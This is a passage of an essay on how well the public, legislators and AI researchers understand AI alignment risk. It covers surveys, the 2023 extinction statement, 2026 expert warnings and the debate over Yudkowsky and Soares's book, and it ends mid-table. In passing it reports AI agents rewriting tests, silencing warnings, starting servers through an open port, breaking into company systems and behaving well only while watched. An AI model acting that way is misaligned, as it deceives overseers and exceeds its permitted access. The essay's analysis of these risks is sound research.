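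Most people, then, don't think of a killer robot first, though it may well be the second thing that comes to mind. Someone can name ChatGPT first and still picture its dangerous successor as a robot with red eyes. The answers also don't show how people think AI works, which Searchlight did ask about. A person who thinks of ChatGPT may believe that it works from a database, a script or learned patterns.

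Gottfried and colleagues also report that 48 per cent of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022. Surveys show no comparable growth in knowledge of how chatbots work. In Pew's 2023 survey 32 per cent answered correctly, and in Searchlight's 2025 survey 28 per cent did. The questions were worded differently, so we can't tell whether knowledge rose or fell slightly, but the later figure should have been much higher if the spread of chatbots had taught most people how they work.

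### Whether people think developers can control AI

The nonprofit Sentience Institute asked more directly about control in a mid-2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). The institute reported that only 27 per cent of the 1,099 American adults surveyed trusted an AI's creators to control "all current and future versions" of it, and that 23 per cent trusted AI companies to put safety over profits.

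People can believe that programmers write an AI's rules and still not trust its creators to keep control of it. They might expect criminals to steal a model or companies to cut corners, or think that "all current and future versions" is too much for anyone to promise. Some may have been unsure, since the 27 per cent is a share of all respondents. Distrust of developers is therefore compatible with a belief that better developers could easily fix the problem.

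Answers to questions about trust also reflect political allegiance. In 2024, 54 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, the figure had risen to 74 per cent among Democrats and fallen to 61 per cent among Republicans, according to Pew data reported in WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. The report suggests that this happened because the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. A change in what people understood about AI is unlikely to have moved the two parties in opposite directions.

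In a national survey, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked a question closer to alignment: whether AI systems can be designed to make decisions in people's best interests. Americans were split. The result is a useful measure of how hard people expect the task to be, but it doesn't show why the pessimists were pessimistic. Someone who doubts that any company wants to serve the public could answer the same way as someone who has read about reward hacking.

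The 2023 AIMS supplement also offers a less direct clue. Pauketat and colleagues asked respondents to what extent current language models had each of 14 capacities, including thinking analytically, having feelings and seeking power. They then used factor analysis to find groups of answers that tended to rise and fall together. "Being rational" and "maintaining human-safe goals" were both closely tied to the same group, with loadings of 0.85 and 0.87, where 1 would be a very close tie. "Seeking power" fell into another group, along with having motivations of one's own and deciding one's own goals.

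People who thought the models were more rational also tended to think that the models' goals were safer. Alignment is hard partly because an AI system can be rational without having safe goals. An agent that cheats by rewriting its tests is showing ability, and more ability would make it better at cheating. The pattern does not prove that respondents thought one trait led to the other, since people who like chatbots may have rated them highly on everything that sounded good.

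In the same survey, respondents who saw more of a mind in language models perceived less threat from AI and trusted it more. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people fear AI because they imagine it has a mind. Respondents who agreed more strongly that reality matches science fiction perceived slightly more risk, but this belief was more strongly linked to trust in AI. These are correlations, so they can't show which attitude came first.

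Some people also think AI can already feel. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) analyses the 2024 AIMS survey, in which 17 per cent of a nationally representative sample believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed and 38 per cent were not sure. An AI system can be misaligned without having feelings. Someone who assumes that misalignment requires feelings may wait for signs of sentience and ignore an agent that quietly switches off an alarm.

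### How many people name AI as a cause of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, measures awareness, which none of these questions does. It asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but an answer of "technology" does not count.

The Observatory has recruited 300 people for these surveys through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. The share who named AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023 and 15 per cent in April 2024. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports 24 per cent in the next survey. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* dates that survey to December 2025 and adds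 a fifth result from later in 2026.

Each survey had 300 people, so chance differences in who takes part can move the result by several percentage points. For a share *p*, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/300). At 24 per cent, this is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. A rise between two surveys has a larger margin because both results are uncertain. That margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins.

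| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error (points) | Rise since previous survey (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | 5 ± 4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 3 ± 5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | 9 ± 6.3 |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | 10 ± 7.2 |

The rises from 15 to 24 per cent and from 24 to 34 per cent both exceed their margins. If awareness had stayed the same, gaps this large would each appear by chance less than once in a hundred pairs of surveys. The first rise only just exceeds its margin, and the second could easily be noise.

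The full title of the latest post adds that "the curve is steepening", which is harder to establish than the rise in awareness. If the fifth survey took place nine months after the fourth, awareness grew by about 1.1 points a month, compared with 0.45 points a month over the previous 20 months. The difference of roughly 0.7 points a month is within its margin of error of about one point, so the pace may not have changed. The post calls the faster growth "somewhat more speculative" than the rise.

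The post tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and to what it calls "the rogue AI summer", which received a lot of media attention. The timing fits, but respondents were not asked where their ideas came from, and polls taken after the Hugging Face break-in are better evidence of the break-in's effect.

These margins also assume a random sample of Americans, which Prolific does not provide. For the 2024 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific and to a nationally representative sample of 1,099. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, but the two groups still differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. The Prolific group was more educated and more liberal, and it saw less risk in AI. In that group, 64 per cent had had a conversation with a robot or an AI, compared with 29 per cent of the other group.

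This could bias the Observatory's results in either direction. People who know more about AI may be more likely to think of it when they list causes of extinction, while people who see less risk in it may be less likely to. The Observatory could not easily correct for this, because differences in age, income, politics and exposure to AI explained little of the gap between the two groups. The claim that 34 per cent "of the US public" is aware is therefore much less secure than the claim that awareness has risen. The rise would be misleading only if the people on Prolific had changed, for example by taking part in more studies about AI.

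When the Existential Risk Observatory posted the 24 per cent result on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the survey would count people as unaware if they had heard of the danger from AI but considered three other dangers more likely. The reader also noted that two people can rank AI in the same place even if one thinks extinction quite likely and the other thinks it almost impossible.

The author accepted both points but doubted that either had much effect. He replied that most people find human extinction almost absurd, and that very few have three other serious extinction worries that could crowd out AI. The Observatory had also tried asking for the probability of extinction, but many people just gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no risk from AI. The two methods usually showed similar trends. He was open to better methods and had already called his own "rough", adding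 that some participants didn't take every question seriously.

His reply about crowding out is not entirely convincing. Respondents have to name three events even if they have no serious worries, and nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid come to mind easily. Someone who had read a whole book about AI risk could still give these answers. The survey therefore probably misses some people who have heard of the danger, and is best read as a measure of how readily AI comes to mind. This matters less for tracking change over time, provided people choose their three answers in much the same way in each survey.

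Another reader thought that if a quarter of the public listed AI among its top three causes of extinction, the work of raising awareness was "just about accomplished". The author was less satisfied, because he thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely. Respondents also count as aware whatever they had in mind, whether they wrote "robots" after watching *The Terminator*, fear that a terrorist will misuse AI to design a virus, or are researchers who worry that training rewards the wrong behaviour.

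## The 2023 extinction statement and later warnings from experts

In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single 22-word sentence calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention alignment or explain why AI could be so dangerous. Someone could sign it out of fear of terrorists using chatbots or of an AI system with its own aims.

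### A sentence written to be signed

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement. He said that human extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

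This kind of silence can sustain itself. If a hundred researchers are worried but each believes the others are not, none of them speaks up or learns that the others are worried too. A public list of names can correct this mistake without explaining the risk. The Center's introduction to the statement lists correcting it as one of the statement's purposes.

According to Hendrycks, the organisers kept the sentence short so that experts could sign it even if they disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. He thought a list of 30 policies would dilute the message. The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had quit Google that month to speak more freely about AI's potential harms. The sentence then reached several leading companies, where some employees signed it.

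More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of its release, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the standard AI textbook's authors, professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders, including Yann LeCun, did not sign. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

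Two months earlier, a longer letter had attracted a different group of signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause quickly. The letter also proposed outside audits, new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

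The letter calling for a pause told readers slightly more about alignment. One clause describes AI systems as minds that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter does not explain why they can't, but its notes list several works on alignment, such as Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The letter also warns about propaganda and job losses, so a reader could support the pause without having thought about control.

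The letter's page now shows more than 31,000 signatures. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, named Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories, and Roose noted that few people from the leading AI companies had signed. The letter asked those companies to halt their most important project, which is reason enough for a chief executive to refuse, whatever else it contained. The small number of signatures from those companies therefore doesn't show that they would only sign something empty.

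The organisers of the 2023 statement could have added an explanation without adding a demand, for example by writing that developers do not yet know how to make a highly capable AI system reliably pursue the aims they intend. That version would have lost signatories who worry only about misuse, and perhaps others who expect engineers to solve the problem in time. Nobody tried it, so the number of signatories it would have lost is unknown.

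Krueger's testimony shows that the difficulty of alignment can be explained in a few sentences. He told the MPs that developers grow AI systems rather than build them, so nobody understands how they work, and that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He also said that developers only know approximately how to give their systems particular values, and that in a superintelligent system a small error might be enough for it to take resources that people need to survive. An MP who followed this would learn more about alignment than they could from the 2023 statement. They would also be hearing a pessimist's account, since Krueger does not expect any amount of investment to solve the testing problem in the foreseeable future.

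Supporters of the statement believed it changed what people could say in public. The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope that it would make extinction a respectable subject for discussion. A signatory later commented there that he almost always shows a slide of the statement and selected signatories when he speaks to business leaders or government officials. He considered the statement's effect large and positive but offered no measurement.

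### How many people agree with it

Pollsters soon asked Americans whether they agreed with the statement, using its exact wording. In early June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 adults and adjusted the results to match the American population, estimating that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. In July, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The institute, which commissioned the poll from YouGov, campaigns for regulation of AI.

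These majorities are real, but it is easy for respondents to agree that a terrible thing should be a priority. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 68 per cent worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reviewed polls and found that people ranked AI below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics when they considered the threats together. Many Americans will therefore agree to put AI alongside nuclear war, but rank it lower when they can compare the two.

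Rethink Priorities also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 per cent, the median was 15 per cent and the most common answer was about 1 per cent. In the organisation's previous survey, which offered verbal categories instead of percentages, 66 per cent chose "not at all likely". Much of the concern suggested by the average probably comes from people who had no firm number in mind.

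*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found from 273 valid responses that only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement in April 2024. The survey also asked students to describe their biggest concerns about AI in their own words. Of the 134 concerns in the published count, 44 were about jobs and nine about extinction. This open-ended question comes closer to measuring awareness because students had to think of the risk themselves, although they had already read the statement if they answered the questions in the published order.

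Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were significantly more likely to agree with the statement (p = 0.005). This seems to support the deficit model, in which knowledge leads people to share experts' concerns, though students who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to choose the class. The classes also may not have covered alignment, and the survey did not test what students had learned.

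### What researchers say when asked separately

A list of signatories shows that many experts are worried but cannot show how many are not. Surveys of researchers give a better estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) summarises the largest one, which AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

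The mean is three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. Suppose three of ten researchers answer 1 per cent, four answer 5 per cent and three answer 45 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, but the mean is (3 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 45)/10 = 15.8 per cent. A campaigner can truthfully report either that the typical researcher puts the risk at one in twenty or that researchers on average put it at about one in six, and these statements will give an audience very different impressions.

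Neither number conflicts with the 2023 statement, since someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of human extinction has good reason to call reducing that risk a global priority. But the survey does show that the signatories' profession as a whole does not expect extinction, despite the impression newspaper headlines can easily give.

These estimates are uncertain, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that different wordings produce substantially different answers. It also notes that researchers' median estimate of the year by which human-level AI has an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares add that expertise could bias the risk estimates in either direction. Researchers may see technical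 obstacles that outsiders miss, but people who chose a career in AI may also be inclined to think its dangers manageable.

Few surveys ask whether AI researchers themselves understand alignment. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers how well they knew four terms from the field: the alignment problem, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. He found most of the participants among researchers with papers at a leading machine learning conference. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

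| Term | Knew it at least fairly well | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

If a third of these experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, legislators can hardly be blamed for not knowing about it. Knowing the terminology is an imperfect measure of understanding, though. An engineer who has watched a model cheat on its tests may understand reward hacking well without knowing the phrase "instrumental convergence". Fifty-one per cent of the respondents also expected advanced AI systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

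Respondents who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

This is the deficit model again, applied to experts, but Field's data support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People who are worried also have more reason to read about alignment, so the worry may have come first. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the fellowship that funded his work, and only about 10 per cent of the people he emailed replied. Respondents' opinions barely changed after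 they read a short passage, such as one by Stuart Russell on the case for worrying about alignment.

The experts he surveyed, like the public, tended to agree with broad statements. 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that those risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but the overlap shows how little we learn about someone's beliefs from their agreement with a general warning.

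### Sceptics, and the charge of marketing

Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Averaging their estimates gives about 50 per cent, a figure both men would reject. Listeners who can't judge the arguments have to judge the experts, and may well prefer whichever one seems to share their values, as many Americans do on climate change. Others may decide that there is nothing to worry about yet because the experts disagree.

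Explaining what the experts disagree about would help such a listener more. Field's respondents fell roughly into two camps. One regarded AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, and the other expected advanced systems to behave more like independent agents. Someone who knows this can usefully ask whether more capable versions of the shopping-site agent would keep cheating in ways their developers can see and correct.

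Many sceptics have reasons worth considering. Some told Roose in 2023 that AI was too immature to threaten humanity, and that biased and incorrect answers were a more pressing problem. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, so "immature" is now a less accurate description of what AI can do, but a break-in is still far from extinction. One of Field's respondents objected that forecasters "extrapolate naively" from graphs, and another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The concern about corporations is compatible with alignment being hard, since a society can have both unscrupulous companies and uncontrollable systems.

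Other critics doubted the motives of the people giving the warning. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. It may also gain from the regulation it asks for. Altman supported government licences for developers of the largest models, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one.

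A possible business motive is a good reason not to treat an executive's signature as proof, but it explains the other signatures less well. Hinton had given up a job at Google, Krueger and Bengio are academics, and a professor who studies pandemics does not sell AI products. If predicting extinction were simply good for business, it would also be odd that Meta did not join its rivals in doing so, since it was competing for the same investors.

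By 2026, some of the people giving warnings were doing so at a financial cost. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had quit before his equity vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) notes that Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, publicly affirmed Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive, which suggests that the company was not just trying to look dangerous. Sincere people can still be wrong, so none of this shows that the warnings are correct.

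The accusation that a warning is marketing does the most damage when the warning gives no reasons. The 2023 statement gives readers nothing to assess except the people who signed it, so doubting their motives means doubting the whole statement. By contrast, readers can examine Krueger's claim that tests can reveal danger but can't prove safety, look for counterexamples and ask an unconnected expert. The claim would be no less true if he owned shares in an AI company.

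### The warnings of 2026

Expert warnings in 2026 were longer and more specific. The most thorough is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its February edition warned that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. These are two of the main reasons why a clean test record proves little. A legislator who read that passage would have learned something about why alignment is hard, but would have had to find it in a long survey of AI's capabilities and risks.

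In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. According to IFP, a think tank, the letter makes three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good way to address them. Unlike the 2023 signatories, the employees agreed on a remedy and described a particular development that made it urgent. But someone could accept all three claims while believing that the serious risk was mass unemployment.

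Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Knowing that developers can miss faults in their own models makes the proposals easier to support, but a voter could just as well support them out of a general distrust of technology companies.

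The fullest argument came at the end of September in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper by 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The industry researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). LeCun, the third of the so-called godfathers of AI, did not take part, as HotNews.ro noted in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

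An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Since a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, fully automating this research could add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

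Whether this leads to an explosion depends on *r*, the return on research effort. If *r* is greater than 1, each improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next one come faster, while below 1 progress slows as the remaining problems get harder. According to 董's Chinese news report, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper's central estimates of *r* are about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If similar returns continued after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

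The authors acknowledge that shortages of computing hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent the explosion. Klainerman, a mathematician, similarly argues that results from existing self-modifying programs do not on their own demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that new data may not settle the matter, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works.

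Loss of control is one of three groups of risks in the paper, along with changes too fast for society to adapt to and a concentration of power in one company or state. The paper's central argument is about speed, so a reader could follow all of it, conclude that there may be very little time to solve alignment, and still not know why it needs solving. A reader who thinks programmers write an AI system's rules might find the idea of millions of tireless programmers reassuring.

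The argument is relevant to the difficulty of alignment, but readers have to make the connection themselves. AI research is easy to automate partly because a benchmark can score a new model immediately, as 董 explains. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers likewise made progress on alignment failures that already had a test. If automation speeds up work that a test can score but helps much less with problems nobody knows how to measure, AI systems could become far more capable without progress on those problems.

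Dawn Song of Meta, who co-wrote the paper, described a related difficulty to the Wall Street Journal. She said that monitoring the work of AI agents now requires other AI, because there are limits to what people can monitor alone (정, 2026, in the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*). This is the problem of scalable oversight, which most of Field's experts either had never heard of or knew only by name.

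## A book on the alignment problem and its effect on a Harvard audience

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which they try to explain to general readers why people would lose control of a superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both had signed the 2023 extinction statement but thought it a severe understatement, as they say in the book's introduction and Datta (2026) notes in the review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Destructive potential of sentient AI*.

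Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. According to the critic Clara Collier in *More Was Possible*, Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence when he started the organisation in 2000. He soon came to fear one instead. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Soares worked on the technical problem for about a decade before giving up on that approach (Exame, 2026, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*).

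### The argument and its images

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with training, which adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a model's behaviour. They compare training to growing a plant, which takes water, soil and sunlight but no knowledge of photosynthesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Scientists can read a person's DNA but can't predict from it how that person will behave, and engineers know even less about how a model's weights produce its behaviour. Readers who understand this comparison will no longer expect a programmer to find a faulty line of code when a model misbehaves.

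The argument then draws an analogy with evolution. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy. Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a Swiss retelling of the argument, uses contraception to make the same point about sex and reproduction.

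Developers likewise cannot put a wish to help people directly into an AI system. They can only reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as users' approval. A system with more power than it had in training might discover that it can get more approval by drugging people, or might have picked up some odder preference that is as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. The shopping-site agent that learned to silence warnings showed the same problem of generalisation. The book also uses the peacock's tail, which hinders escape from predators, to show how hard it is to predict what a selection process will produce.

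Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a real test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, but the model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task. They take this as an early sign that AI systems will pursue their aims with great persistence.

An AI system with strange aims could be dangerous without hating anyone. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear their forests for the land. A superintelligence would want resources for almost any aim, which Watson compares to drivers having to stop for petrol wherever they are going. According to the book, it would be no more likely to create a good future for people by chance than people are to build houses that happen to have a prime number of stones.

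They then argue that people would lose the conflict. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human opponent, even though nobody can predict which moves it will make. They call the first kind of prediction an "easy call" and the second a "hard call". They include a fictional story of how an AI system might take over, but regard the details as a hard call. Even a system only as clever as a human genius would have large advantages, since it could copy itself in moments and work without rest.

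The last step explains why engineers could not correct the problem along the way. Soares told Exame that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Once a system could succeed, a mistake in its aims would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake. The authors therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Under their proposal, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas developers train leading models on tens of thousands.

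A reader who follows the first half of this argument learns a good deal about why alignment is hard. The steps from there to extinction are more disputed. A reader could reasonably accept the point about sugar but doubt that AI systems will pursue goals as persistently as the authors expect.

### What readers made of it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, an anniversary post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), reports that the book was an instant bestseller and drew praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026, and Spanish and Japanese translations followed that spring. Books of this kind rarely reach such a varied audience, but sales can't show how many buyers finished this one or what they learned.

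Reviewers disagreed about how well the book explains the subject. El Español's *'Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos'* (2026) praised its clear language and accessible examples. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should have been a wake-up call but was "such a chore to read". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* found the argument urgent but not well developed.

The reviews are also a small, informal test of what attentive readers take away. Datta found that the first part of the book "brings great clarity", and correctly reported that engineers do not fully understand how their models produce answers. But he also wrote that engineers know "the weights to give to various parameters", which wrongly implies that people choose these numbers, when training sets them automatically. He introduced the subject as fear of a "sentient" AI, although the argument does not require an AI system to have feelings.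 El Español presented the 22-word statement of 2023 as the book's emphatic conclusion, but the authors had called it an understatement.

Watson's writer read the book as claiming that superintelligence must lead to extinction. The title invites that reading, but Soares's view is less absolute. He told the magazine Persuasion that everyone's death is "the most likely outcome". In Exame, he compared the title to a warning that the passengers will die if their bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, in his analogy, but it makes sense to stop before discussing the exact odds. He thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

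### Critics and replies

Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligence, wrote one of the most detailed critical reviews. She objects mainly to the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." In her view, this assumes that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it, so that nothing engineers learn from today's systems will apply to the dangerous one. If progress is continuous, even if fast, engineers will have more than one shot. She complains that the book gives the assumption of a leap only two sentences in the introduction.

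Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her essay that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on such a leap. His reply has some merit, because however gradual the progress, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and an agent that behaves well only while being checked could have a clean record until then. But gradual progress would also give engineers years of practice on weaker systems that misbehave openly. The authors therefore still need to show that lessons from those systems won't carry over to stronger ones.

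Vaniver, a commenter on LessWrong, suggested that "insufficient" might describe the authors' view of current research more clearly than "irrelevant". The authors call the people who try to read a model's inner workings heroes, but point out that people can see a model's dangerous thoughts without knowing how to build a model that doesn't have them.

MIRI staff make a fuller case for rapid progress in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a free essay separate from the book. It cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best players. Collier points to language models instead. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has now spent years there. Go is probably the weaker guide to progress across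 all intellectual tasks, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

Collier's other main objection is that developers train today's models on human writing, which may make their aims less alien than the authors expect. The book cites "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot persona that flew into a jealous rage at a journalist, but does not mention that developers have since made such outbursts very rare. Collier agrees that developers' methods may not work on much more capable systems, but thinks the book should have told readers about this success too.

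When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots should not give people hope, he answered with the analogy to evolution. His answer therefore depends on whether that analogy is sound. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a video version of the book's case, comes with a list of critiques, including two essays against drawing such lessons from evolution. Unlike evolution, which can't look ahead, engineers can notice that a model has acquired the wrong preference and retrain it. Chen and colleagues' AI agents did this for ten known failures. The analogy is stronger for failures that nobody has noticed.

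Adam Becker, a science writer, attacked the book in The Atlantic. According to a summary of his review by the Japanese writer yomoyomo, Becker thinks the authors have given AI the desires of a billionaire, such as a hunger for power and resources. Soares explains those desires differently. He told Exame that developers train AI systems on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and that the systems pick up whatever behaviour helps to solve them, including hoarding resources and cheating. Researchers have documented the cheating many times, but there is less evidence for the hoarding, so Becker's suspicion is more reasonable there.

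Few of these replies are in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to cover their entire core argument, and that they answer further questions on a website. Readers who never visit the site will see much less of the debate.

### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the case to an audience at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, a physicist and science educator there, moderated the event, and he and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, talked with Kestin for about 35 and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments collected from colleagues, including the idea that models trained on human data may be better at interpreting human goals.

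Kestin and Soares reused the question about extinction or severe disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but told respondents to assume that companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Respondents chose from seven answers ranging from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They also rated their confidence in that answer and their agreement with the 2023 extinction statement, and gave their occupation. The second survey added a question about how much they had heard of the subject before that day.

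About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its band, the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

The median exaggerates the change because it can only move in whole bands. With 89 people, it is the 45th answer in order of size. If 44 people had chosen 60 per cent or more before the talk and 45 had done so afterwards, the median would have risen from 50 to 70 per cent because of one person. In fact, 54 people gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

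Those who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Prior exposure | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
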